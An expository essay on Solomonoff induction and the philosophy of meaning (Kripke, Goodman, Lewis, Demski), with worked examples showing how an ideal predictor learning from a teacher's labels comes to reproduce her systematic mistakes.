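# Learning what people mean from people who make mistakes: Solomonoff induction and the search for a better prior

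## Solomonoff induction and the task of learning a word from examples

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of learning from experience, published in 1964 by the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It describes an idealised learner that considers every hypothesis a computer could carry out, gives simpler hypotheses more weight before seeing any evidence, and then adjusts the weights by the ordinary rules of probability. Nobody can run the procedure, because it requires unlimited computation, but machine learning theorists use it to describe how well a learner could predict with no limits on time or memory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that it essentially solves the old philosophical problem of how to draw general conclusions from particular observations.

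People teach one another words by pointing at examples, and they sometimes point at the wrong thing. A pupil can usually learn the word anyway, but an ideal predictor of the teacher's behaviour learns what the teacher will say next, including the mistakes.

### Programs as hypotheses

In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program, a finite list of instructions that prints a string of 0s and 1s. The string can encode any digital data, such as daily rainfall records or a photograph. A program fits the observations so far if its output begins with them, and the rest of its output is its prediction.

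The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer given the right code. The code is a string of bits, so every program has a definite length. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes the kind of machine the theory needs, which reads its code from left to right, may write output along the way, and never erases a bit it has written. Its output can therefore grow as a record of observations grows.

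The length of the shortest program that prints a string x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. With U for the universal machine,

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists of a thousand 9s, and a single line of code prints it. The other is random, and no program that prints it is much shorter than the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits to store. A number's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and "simple" in this theory means only that the complexity is low. The definition also covers hypotheses that only give probabilities for what comes next. Their complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities.

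A prior is the weight that a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The *universal prior* halves the weight for every extra bit of program, so that a program of L bits gets 2^−L. The probability of a string x is the sum of these weights over the programs that print it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the program would no longer print x if its last bit were removed. Without that condition, the same program would count many times, once for every string of unused bits that could be added to its end.

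The weights come from choosing each bit of a program by coin toss and running the result on a universal machine. The tosses produce a given 10-bit program about once in a thousand attempts, and a given 20-bit program about once in a million. M(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when it runs this random code. If the observations were coin tosses, they would have no pattern to learn. Random code can produce patterns because a given short program comes up far more often than a given long one, and a short program can print a long string only by following some rule.

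One can also define the hypotheses as rules that assign probabilities to observations, give each rule ν the weight 2^−K(ν), and take the weighted average of the probabilities they assign. This average makes the arithmetic easier, and Rathmanner and Hutter explain that it agrees with M(x) up to a constant factor.

### A prediction by hand

Suppose a learner has observed 0101 and must predict the next bit. Assume only four programs exist, with lengths made up for this example.

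| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Probability it gives to 0101 | Prior × probability | Weight after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for each bit | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.1 |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 8/256 | 0.8 |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 8 | 1/256 | 1 | 1/256 | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence in probability theory, multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its *likelihood*, the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The shortest program started with the most weight but is eliminated at the second bit, because it predicted a 0 and the bit was a 1. The other three products are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 1.

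To predict the fifth bit, the learner averages over the surviving programs. Alternation predicts a 0 with certainty and contributes 0.8. The coin assigns a 0 probability one half and contributes 0.05, and the last program contributes nothing. The learner expects a 0 with probability 0.85. If a 0 comes, the last program drops out, the coin's product halves, and alternation has 16/17 of the weight, about 94 per cent. The learner never settles on one program. The program that stores 0101 and then does something arbitrary fits the first four bits as perfectly as alternation does, and it starts with less weight only because it is longer.

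### Log loss

Log loss measures how bad a probabilistic forecast was. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, about 6.6 bits when p is 1/100, and infinite when p is 0. The probabilities of successive observations multiply, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on a string is the sum of the losses on its bits.

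Log loss is measured in the same bits as the length of a program. As *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains, every probability distribution P has a matching code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits to encode the data x. The log loss of a hypothesis is therefore the length of the message that would convey the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. Sending the hypothesis first and then that message gives a *two-part description* of the data, which consists of a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained.

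For a hypothesis h of length L, the total length of this description is

L − log₂ P(data | h) = −log₂ ( 2^−L × P(data | h) ).

The bracket on the right holds the prior times the likelihood. "Length plus log loss" and "prior times likelihood" are therefore the same score on two scales, and reducing the total by one bit doubles the weight of the hypothesis. *Learning Efficient Disambiguation* also explains this equivalence. In the example, length plus log loss is 5 + 0 bits for alternation, 4 + 4 for the coin, and 8 + 0 for the program that stores the past. Totals of 5, 8 and 8 bits give weights in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1, as in the table.

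Each extra bit of program length exactly offsets a one-bit improvement in fit, whatever the program describes. The coin example shows this. A machine with no coin to toss can reach the same result with a 4-bit instruction to copy whatever code follows, and 0101 as that code, which makes an 8-bit program that prints the observations. A rule that takes 40 bits to state therefore improves the score once it saves more than 40 bits of log loss, whether it describes the world or a person's bad habits.

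### The choice of machine, and the limits of the theory

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1, because a designer could have built the string into the hardware. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed interpreter program, so a string's complexity on one machine differs from its complexity on another by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Changing the machine likewise changes the universal prior by at most a constant factor.

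That constant can be large. A 1,000-bit interpreter allows weights to differ by a factor of up to 2^1000. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for a particular string, the difference can be made any size by choosing the two machines to suit. The constant's effect becomes negligible with unlimited data, but it may decide the outcome when there are only a few hundred examples. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend "natural" machines, roughly those with a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, but they concede that no such reference machine has been agreed on. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the universal prior as "completely objective".

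M(x) also cannot be computed, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. One can still approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. However, a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that predictions cannot be approximated even from below. Successive estimates of a prediction do approach the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

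A different definition would not solve this problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg takes the argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by computing the predictor's forecast and then writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

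Sterkenburg is sceptical of the theory. Its proven merit is that its predictions converge on the true probabilities for any computable source of data. The proof uses the fact that the average gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight, but it does not use the preference for short programs. The theory therefore does not show that Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring simple explanations, leads to the truth. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the idea, originally Solomonoff's, that the theory is a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit, and every approximation loses the guarantee of convergence that made the ideal attractive. Any learner that people can build has a restrictive bias, and Sterkenburg advises thinking carefully about what that bias is or should be.

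This criticism of what the theory justifies seems right, but the theory still has a more modest use as a test case. It describes a learner with unlimited computation and access to every computable hypothesis. If such a learner still adopts its teacher's mistakes, the cause can't be too little computation or too few hypotheses, so we have to look at the prior, the way the score treats the data, or the data themselves.

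### Alice's pictures

Suppose Alice wants to teach the word "dog" by labelling 1,000 pictures 1 for dog or 0 for not-dog. Her labels are right except that she mistakes every husky in snow for a wolf, and so marks 50 pictures of huskies 0. This is a *systematic error* because it follows a pattern that a short program can predict, whereas no program could predict random slips. The *intended concept* is the rule Alice is trying to convey, and the *labeller* is the process that produces her actual labels, including the mistakes. Assuming for now that a husky is a dog whatever Alice writes, the intended concept and the labeller agree on 950 pictures and differ on 50.

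Solomonoff induction in its original form predicts strings, so the task needs some translation. Rathmanner and Hutter write the pictures x and the labels c one after another as a single string,

x₁ c₁ x₂ c₂ … xₙ cₙ xₙ₊₁,

and ask for the next symbol. In this *sequence setting* a hypothesis may make use of everything earlier in the string. It may even be a program with no notion of a dog in it, only instructions for learning from the labels so far.

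The sequence setting also requires the learner to predict the pictures, which is far harder than sorting them. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The sorting rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic account of which films exist would be very complex. The usual bound on the learner's errors depends on the complexity of inputs and labels together, so it is a weak guarantee for the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a better bound for sorting rules that run within a set time limit. The squared errors on the labels then sum to at most a polynomial in the length of the rule, whatever the inputs are.

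The *labelling setting* takes the pictures as given. Each hypothesis receives one picture at a time and returns probabilities for its label, with separate randomness for each picture, so that its answer about one picture cannot depend on the labels of others. The learner as a whole still learns from earlier labels, because they shift the weights. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, set out this version in 2008 under the name of operator induction, and one of his examples was the sorting of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. After n labelled pictures the weight of a hypothesis h, before rescaling, is

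2^−length(h) × h(c₁ | x₁) × h(c₂ | x₂) × … × h(cₙ | xₙ),

and the learner predicts the label of a new picture by averaging over the hypotheses with these weights. In bits, the score is the length of h plus its log loss on each label. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the same sum to define the two-part code for labels, with the difference that it keeps only the model with the lowest total.

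A human pupil who has studied Alice's 1,000 pictures may well call a new picture of a husky in snow a dog. On finding that Alice marked it 0, the pupil may conclude that she made a mistake. Similarly, children catch their teachers' arithmetic mistakes using standards they learned from those teachers.

By the convergence theorem, the ideal predictor's forecasts approach Alice's labelling behaviour, so after enough pictures it will give a high probability to the label 0 for a husky in snow. This is a correct forecast of what Alice will write, and log loss rewards it. A pupil who used "95 per cent dog" as a forecast of her label would lose 4.3 bits each time she marked such a picture 0, while a learner that had picked up her habit would lose almost nothing.

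From the same labels, the pupil has learned the concept Alice was trying to teach, even though it predicts her labels less well than Solomonoff induction does. The pupil did this with far less computing power and far fewer hypotheses. The pupil can also expect Alice to write "not-dog" while believing that the picture shows a dog. In either setting, Solomonoff induction only predicts what Alice will write, and it is far from obvious how to change it so that it also judges what the picture shows.

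## What makes a label a mistake

We can't tell from the labels alone whether Alice's 50 labels of 0 are errors. They look like errors because a husky is a dog in any weather, but a teacher who used "dog" for every dog except huskies in snow would have produced the same thousand labels without making any mistakes.

For each picture, one can ask "Is this a dog?", "Would Alice call this a dog?" and "Should Alice call this a dog?" For a husky in snow, the answers are yes, no and yes. A vet could answer the first question without knowing anything about Alice. Answering the second requires studying Alice, and the animal matters only through its effect on her. The third answer depends on both the animal and what Alice means by "dog".

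What a thing is and what someone should call it usually match, but they can differ when two people use a word differently. For example, an American can truthfully say that hot fried potatoes are not chips and still agree that a British cook should call them chips.

People who have learned a word can easily distinguish whether it applies to something from whether their teacher would say it does. Someone who knows what a chair is can ask whether a thing has a seat and a back, and whether a person could sit on it to work or eat. The answers help to decide whether it is a chair, regardless of the teacher's opinion. It is harder to explain what makes it true that a teacher should have said something else.

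### Kripke's argument from error

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his interpretation of the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke speaks through an imaginary sceptic, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. It uses an invented function called quus:

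x quus y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she should answer 5 to keep to her past meaning. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but asks which fact about Jones makes it false.

1. If Jones meant addition by "plus", some fact about her made it so.
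2. That fact must favour addition over every rival function, and it must settle which answers are correct, including answers she has never given.
3. Her past answers don't do this, because they fit quus equally well.
4. Instructions in her mind don't do it either, because the sceptic can reinterpret them too. If she adds by counting marbles, perhaps "count" also meant something odd.
5. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, don't do it.
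6. Other candidates fail as well, among them mental images, the simplicity of addition, and a basic state of meaning addition that nothing else explains.
7. Therefore no fact makes it true that Jones meant addition, and the same reasoning applies to every speaker and every word.

The sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and perfect arithmetic, so the argument is about whether there is anything for her to know, not how well she could know it.

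Step 5 is the step that bears on Alice. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. On the simplest dispositional theory, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This improves on a theory based on past answers, because Jones could be disposed to answer 125 even if nobody had ever asked him the question. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, counts three objections that Kripke made to the dispositional theory. First, speakers are also disposed to make mistakes. Second, their dispositions do not cover every possible use of a word, since some numbers are too long to read out in a lifetime. Third, meaning concerns what a speaker should say, not what she is disposed to say.

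The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates the objection from mistakes with Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, then by "plus" she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. In Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), a speaker calls horses "horse", but on a dark night she would also call certain horsey-looking cows "horse". The same theory implies that her word means "horse or cow", and that she would be right about the cows.

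Likewise, if Alice's dispositions determine what she means, then by "dog" she means "dog, unless it is a husky in snow", and all 1,000 labels are correct. Solomonoff induction approaches a complete account of how she labels pictures, but it has no notion of a mistake, for the same reason that the dispositional theory has none. Even a perfect prediction of her labels would not show which of them were wrong.

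The argument does not need a moral "should". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical "ought", one that depends on an aim. Alice should write 1 for the husky if she wants to use "dog" in the sense she has given it.

Boghossian accepts the objection from mistakes but rejects the sceptic's conclusion that no sentence has a factual meaning. He argues that this conclusion undermines itself, because it relies on a notion of truth that it rules out. In his view meaning is real, but it cannot be captured without talking about meaning.

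### Ideal conditions

An obvious fix is to count only the dispositions a speaker has in good conditions. The speaker who takes a cow for a horse at night would not do so by day, so we could use her daytime answers to determine what she means.

Kripke replied with a dilemma about how to describe the good conditions, using very large sums as his example. If the description is physical, and gives Jones a bigger brain and a longer life, nobody knows what she would answer, and she might go mad. If the conditions are instead those in which she carries out her intentions for the word "plus", the description relies on what she intends, which is what the theory had to explain.

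Boghossian extends the charge of circularity to everyday words. What people believe when they see something depends on what else they believe. Someone may mistake a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, because he thinks no other birds live nearby, or because he trusts the Pope and the Pope has called it a magpie. Endlessly many background beliefs could mislead him. Ideal conditions would have to exclude all of them, and nobody can identify them without already having an account of what beliefs are about.

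Alice's error is of this kind. She sees the husky clearly, but she believes that a grey animal with pointed ears in the snow is a wolf, and brighter light would not change her mind. A proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which Boghossian also discusses, would not help either. It holds that the conditions that count are those in which the speaker first learned the word, but Alice's pupil learns "dog" from 1,000 labels, 50 of which are wrong.

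In 2020 the philosopher Jared Warren offered a more careful version. He counts a situation as normal when nothing, such as drunkenness or exhaustion, interferes with the speaker's general thinking. He also requires a stable disposition, so that the share of deviant answers approaches zero as the questions go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could meet these conditions while meaning some quus-like function, and her sums would then be wrong wherever that function differs from addition. Excluding this case would require a clause about what she means, which would be circular. A defender of Warren could answer that his theory defines her meaning by these answers, so the case cannot arise. Alice's mistake about the husky is harder to explain away, because she makes it consistently while sober and rested.

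The designer of a learner can tell it that labels given in haste or in bad light are less reliable, without having to reduce meaning to anything else. This information is useful, but the designer has to supply it, because a record of pictures and labels contains no judgement about which conditions are good.

### Correction by the community

Most people would label the husky a dog, so perhaps Alice is wrong because her label differs from theirs. In Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, people may say that a speaker means green by "green" if they observe that her use agrees with theirs in enough cases. Crispin Wright, in his 1980 book on Wittgenstein's philosophy of mathematics, went further and held that communal assent sets the standard of correctness, so the community itself has no standard to meet.

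Boghossian objects that communities make systematic errors too. If one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people just like her. If the community's agreement settled what "horse" means, the word would mean "horse or cow", and by definition nobody would be mistaken. He accepts that agreement among people who have not colluded gives some reason to believe what they say, but he argues that agreement is not the same as truth.

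If a hundred people labelled Alice's pictures and the learner took the majority view, her confusion about huskies would disappear from the data. But a stuffed toy so lifelike that nearly everyone labels it a dog would still be labelled a dog. A majority vote is useful for removing errors that few people share, but it keeps the errors that most people make, so "mistake" can't simply mean "minority opinion".

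### Grue, and why examples are never enough

Quus resembles an older puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is *grue* if it is green before some future time t and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The two descriptions differ only from t onward, so the emeralds examined so far support both equally.

A finite set of examples doesn't determine the labels that follow it. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to label ten new pictures, and each is a possible continuation of Alice's 1,000 labels. Half of them label the next picture 1 and half label it 0. A learner that gave every continuation equal weight would always give the next label a 50 per cent chance of being 1, however many labels it had seen. To learn anything, it has to give some continuations more weight than others before it sees any examples.

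Goodman pointed out that whether "green" seems simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green from then on) would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would find "green" the more complicated word. Program length has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

Goodman's puzzle is harder when the teacher can make mistakes. The examples no longer rule out the concepts that disagree with them, because each disagreement may be a mistake. Even "cat" fits Alice's labels if she was wrong about nearly every dog and every cat. The learner therefore needs prior expectations about both which concepts teachers are likely to teach and what mistakes they are likely to make.

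David Lewis proposed a source for the preference about concepts in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them really resemble one another, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits how people use it. "Green" therefore refers to green, and "plus" to addition, since instances of quaddition are less alike than instances of addition; Lewis wrote that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". He took naturalness to be an objective feature of the world, so it would not change with the speaker's vocabulary as simplicity does in Goodman's example.

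The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses several objections to the idea that naturalness fixes what words refer to. Boghossian (2015) saw no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. People also know what they mean by "plus" without working out which candidate is the most natural. And if naturalness fixes reference, speakers seem to contribute too little to what they mean. This last objection matters for a pupil because people deliberately teach unnatural concepts, such as "weekend" and "taxable income".

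Lewis's principle uses naturalness to choose among the candidates that fit a speaker's use of a word. "Dog" does not fit all of Alice's labels, but "dog, unless it is a husky in snow" does. If naturalness only breaks ties between perfect fits, a learner will choose the unnatural concept. To reach "dog", the learner must let naturalness outweigh 50 contrary labels. It therefore needs a rule for how many contrary labels a given gain in naturalness can outweigh, which Lewis's principle does not provide.

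### Learning from feedback that may be wrong

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, argues that everything a speaker says or would say counts towards what she means, and that any part of it may be mistaken. Kripke's critics therefore need not pick out a special class of dispositions that cannot be wrong. Someone who calls a distant, badly lit raccoon a "cat" would call it a "raccoon" from closer up, and would deny that cats turn into raccoons as she approaches. Her use of "cat" is a mistake because it conflicts with these firmer habits. Jackman describes meaning as a "centre of gravity" of use. In the version he favours, the right interpretation of a speaker's words makes true the sentences she would still accept after noticing and resolving all the conflicts in her usage.

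This reply seems the best, partly because it does not try to derive meaning from facts that exclude it. However, it needs more evidence than Alice's pupil has. The 1,000 labels are consistent with one another and conflict only when combined with her other opinions, for example that huskies are dogs and that an animal stays the same kind of animal when it snows.

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski turns a similar idea into a research agenda for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. By normativity he means correct behaviour, or what one "should" do. People's behaviour contains a great deal of information about what is correct, but a learner that only copies it will copy their errors too. People can also mark behaviour as good or bad, or state rules, but Demski considers any one piece of feedback "suspect", because people's approval is not fully reliable and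 their rules hold only in typical cases.

His main example is a child learning a language, who hears slips and bad grammar along with correct speech and has to treat some of it as unreliable. Children do pick up some mistakes, but people also have the idea of not copying mistakes, which a language model trained only to imitate human text lacks. Nobody can give the child a complete set of rules, because native speakers cannot state all the rules they follow. They are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, so they can often correct what they have just said.

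A learner could overrule a piece of feedback even if none of its sources is infallible. Suppose the learner has three reports about one husky. Alice labels a picture of the husky in snow "not-dog" and a picture of it indoors "dog", and the husky's owner says "dog". Assume that each report has a 90 per cent chance of being right, that the errors are independent, and that the odds were even at the start. Each "dog" multiplies the odds that the animal is a dog by 9, and the "not-dog" divides them by 9. The final odds are 9 to 1, so the learner concludes with 90 per cent confidence that the animal is a dog and that Alice's label for the picture in snow was wrong.

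The figure of nine in ten could itself come from experience. If two sources are equally reliable, each right with probability r, and they err independently, they agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)².

Suppose they agree on 82 per cent of pictures. Then r is either 0.9 or 0.1, and their answers alone cannot show which. Both sources may be right nine times in ten, or both may be wrong nine times in ten and agree because they usually give the same wrong label. A learner can revise its trust in any one source, but it must start by assuming that its sources are right more often than not. Calculating r this way also assumes that their errors are independent, which is false if Alice and the owner learned their animals from the same faulty book.

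Demski's proposal is more a set of requirements than a finished method. A loss function is a formula that scores a learner's behaviour, and the learner tries to improve its score. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, starts from the problem that nobody has a perfect loss function. If somebody did, there would be no need to doubt feedback.

### A slip, a confusion and a borderline case

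Suppose Alice looks at a poodle and means to press 1 but presses 0. If someone shows her the picture again, she withdraws the label. Every account except the crude dispositional one counts this as a mistake. It disappears under better conditions, other people would correct it, and it conflicts with the rest of what she says. A learner could find many such slips by asking for each label twice, but it would still have to be told that a considered answer counts for more than a hasty one.

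The husky in snow is different, because Alice would defend her label. If someone asked again, she would still say "wolf" and point to the grey coat and the ears. But she believes that huskies are dogs, so she would change the label if she learned that the animal was her neighbour's husky. She is wrong about the animal, and her label is a mistake by her own standards for using the word.

A more stubborn Alice might know all the facts about the animal and still insist that huskies are not dogs. On Jackman's account, an opinion that survives every revision helps to fix what she means, so she may mean something different by "dog" than other people do. By the community's standard, she is misusing a public word. Under the hypothetical "should", the choice between these verdicts depends on her aim. If she wants to teach the word as English speakers use it, she is mistaken by her own standard. She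 could give the same labels without being mistaken if she were introducing a private term.

Finally, suppose a picture shows the offspring of a wolf and a dog, and neither biology nor ordinary usage settles what to call it. Alice writes 0. There is a definite answer to what she would write, but there may be no fact about whether the animal is a dog, in which case she can't be wrong about it. A learner that must classify every label as correct or mistaken will have to invent either an error or a rule that makes her label correct. Probabilities don't solve this by themselves, because a learner could give "dog" the same 50 per cent chance whether it is ignorant of a fact that a blood test would reveal or there is no such fact.

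### What a learner needs before it can find a mistake

In the labelling setting, each hypothesis gives only probabilities for what Alice will write. For "mistake" to have a meaning, a hypothesis must also represent what the picture shows according to the concept she is teaching. A mistake is then a label that differs from what the picture shows under that concept, and a borderline case is a picture for which the concept gives no definite answer.

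Adding the quantity is not enough, because two hypotheses about what Alice is teaching can predict the same labels. In one, she is teaching "dog" and mislabels huskies in snow, and in the other, she is teaching "dog, unless it is a husky in snow" and makes no mistakes. Both assign the same probability to every label she could write, so their likelihoods stay equal however many pictures she labels. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior weights therefore stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights.

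The learner can separate the two only with a prior that favours one of them or with evidence of another kind. Alice's remark that huskies are dogs can count as evidence that she mislabelled the husky only if the learner already takes both her remarks and her labels as fallible reports of whether the animal is a dog. A pure predictor would treat the remark as one more thing she tends to say, and learn to forecast it alongside her labels.

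## Why a universal predictor comes to share the teacher's errors

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a theorem about how well his ideal learner predicts. Suppose some process μ generates the data. It may be any rule that a computer could carry out, with coin tosses if it needs them, and K(μ) is its complexity in bits. At each step, take the probability that the learner gives to a 0, subtract the probability that μ gives to it, square the difference, and average over all the data that μ might have produced so far. Added up over an endless run of data, these averages come to at most

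(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ).

If μ takes 3,000 bits to state, the total is at most about 1,040. A learner whose forecasts always differed from μ's by 0.1 or more would add at least 0.01 to the total at every step and exceed that limit after about 104,000 steps. Large differences must therefore become rare, and the learner's probabilities approach those of μ.

### The proof

Chater and Vitányi (2007) set out the proof in four steps in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, a paper on whether children could learn to speak just by listening.

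1. The learner's probability M(x) for a string x is a weighted sum over all hypotheses. One of them is μ, with weight 2^−K(μ), and no term in the sum is negative. Therefore M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x) for every x, a property called *dominance*. In logarithms, the learner's total log loss on x is at most K(μ) bits more than the loss of μ itself.
2. Since this is true of every string, it is also true on average over the strings that μ produces.
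3. Because log losses add up along a string, the average extra losses at the first symbol, the second, and so on total at most K(μ) bits.
4. If μ gives a 0 the probability p and the learner gives it q, then (p − q)² is at most ln 2 / 2 times the average extra log loss at that step. Adding up the steps gives the theorem.

The first step holds even if μ is not the true source of the data. Sterkenburg explains that, on any string, the learner's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most −log₂ of the hypothesis's initial weight. A 3,000-bit hypothesis that predicts Alice's labels perfectly has zero log loss, so the learner's total log loss on her labels is at most 3,000 bits, however many she writes.

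### Convergence to the labeller

In Alice's case, the data are the labels she wrote, so μ is the labeller. The intended concept does not appear in the theorem. If Alice gives every husky in snow the label 0, that habit is part of μ, just as her ability to recognise a poodle is, and the learner's forecasts come to reflect both.

The same proof works in the labelling setting and requires only that a computer with access to coin tosses could imitate the teacher. Chater and Vitányi argue that human speakers meet this condition even if random disturbances in the brain affect what they say, as long as each utterance depends on a finite amount of randomness.

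The theorem limits the learner's errors only on data that μ is likely to produce. If Alice never labels a picture of a fox, the learner can predict any label for foxes without increasing its total error. But she regularly labels huskies in snow, so its predictions for those pictures have to match her labels.

The number of errors the learner makes when it has to guess a label outright is also bounded. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, give the bound as E + O(√E), where E is the number of errors made by an "informed predictor" that knows μ. The learner's extra errors grow no faster than √E, so for large E they are few relative to E.

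The informed predictor knows how likely Alice is to write 1 for each picture. A guess counts as an error if it differs from what she wrote, so a vet who identified every animal correctly would make 50 errors on her 1,000 pictures and about 50 in every thousand after that. If all of Alice's mistakes follow a rule, the informed predictor makes no errors.

In that case the log-loss bound directly limits the number of wrong guesses. A learner that guesses the likelier label can be wrong only when it gave the actual label a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit to its log loss. If the labeller is 3,000 bits long, the learner can guess wrong at most 3,000 times. After its last wrong guess, it gives the same label as Alice to every picture she labels, including every husky in snow.

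### Why the exact concept drops out

As an exact rule, the intended concept gives probability 0 to the label "not-dog" for a husky. The first time Alice gives a husky that label, Bayes' rule multiplies the exact rule's weight by 0, and no later evidence can restore it. This happens even though the intended concept is simpler than the labeller and therefore starts with more weight under the universal prior.

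Leike and Hutter discuss the same effect for the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A single white raven reduces the learner's belief in it to zero, however many black ravens came before. This is reasonable because a white raven shows that the hypothesis is false. Alice's label for the husky shows only that she doesn't always label dogs correctly, not that a husky isn't a dog. But the learner's hypotheses are about her labels, so the exact rule for dogs and the claim that she follows it are a single hypothesis.

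The concept can survive only as *concept with noise*, which expects Alice to follow the intended concept but to flip each label with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.05, each label she gets right costs this hypothesis −log₂ 0.95 = 0.074 bits, and each mistake costs −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits. When 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the average cost is

h(0.05) = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits per label.

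### When the learner adopts the errors

Suppose the intended concept takes a = 1,000 bits to state, and the rule for Alice's mistakes takes another e = 2,000 bits. That rule is long because it has to recognise both a husky and snow from pixels. Suppose also that 5 per cent of her labels are wrong, however many pictures she labels.

Three hypotheses then compete. Guessing gives each label a probability of one half, takes almost no program, and loses 1 bit per label. Concept with noise takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.286 bits per label (the few bits needed to state ε make no difference here). The hypothesis that predicts the errors takes 3,000 bits and loses nothing. After N pictures, the totals of length plus log loss are

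- N for guessing,
- 1,000 + 0.286N for concept with noise,
- 3,000 for the hypothesis that predicts the errors.

| Pictures | Guessing | Concept with noise | Predicts the errors | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,286 | 3,000 | Guessing |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,144 | 3,000 | Concept with noise |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,288 | 3,000 | Predicts the errors |

The concept with noise hypothesis overtakes guessing when N reaches a / (1 − h(ε)), about 1,400 pictures. The hypothesis that predicts the errors overtakes concept with noise when N reaches e / h(ε), about 7,000 pictures, and stays ahead after that. The full mixture also contains cruder rules, such as "anything furry with four legs is a dog", so a real run would have more stages.

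Alice's original 1,000 pictures are too few for this learner to do better than guess, although they were enough for the human pupil, who already knew a lot about animals. Between 1,400 and 7,000 pictures, the learner behaves as the pupil does, and gives the label "dog" a 95 per cent chance when shown a new husky in snow. It does so only because it has not yet seen enough mistakes to justify a 2,000-bit rule that predicts them. More lessons from the same teacher make it worse at identifying dogs.

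The odds reverse abruptly around 7,000 pictures, from more than a million to one in favour of concept with noise at 6,900 to more than a million to one against it at 7,100. Each time Alice marks a husky in snow 0, the odds in favour of the hypothesis that predicts her errors rise 20-fold, because concept with noise gave that label only a 5 per cent chance. Each correct label multiplies those odds by about 1.05. By the 7,000th picture, some 350 huskies in snow have contributed 1,513 bits and the other 6,650 pictures have contributed 492, which together just exceed the 2,000 bits needed to specify the rule.

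Concept with noise may never lead. It does so only if e / h(ε) is larger than a / (1 − h(ε)), which with these figures means that the error rule must take more than about 400 bits. If the program for "dog" already contains a part that recognises huskies, the error rule might take only 200 bits. A hypothesis of 1,200 bits would then predict every label, and it would overtake guessing at 1,200 pictures, before concept with noise does. A simple confusion in the teacher is therefore more harmful than a complicated one, because the learner may learn it along with the concept.

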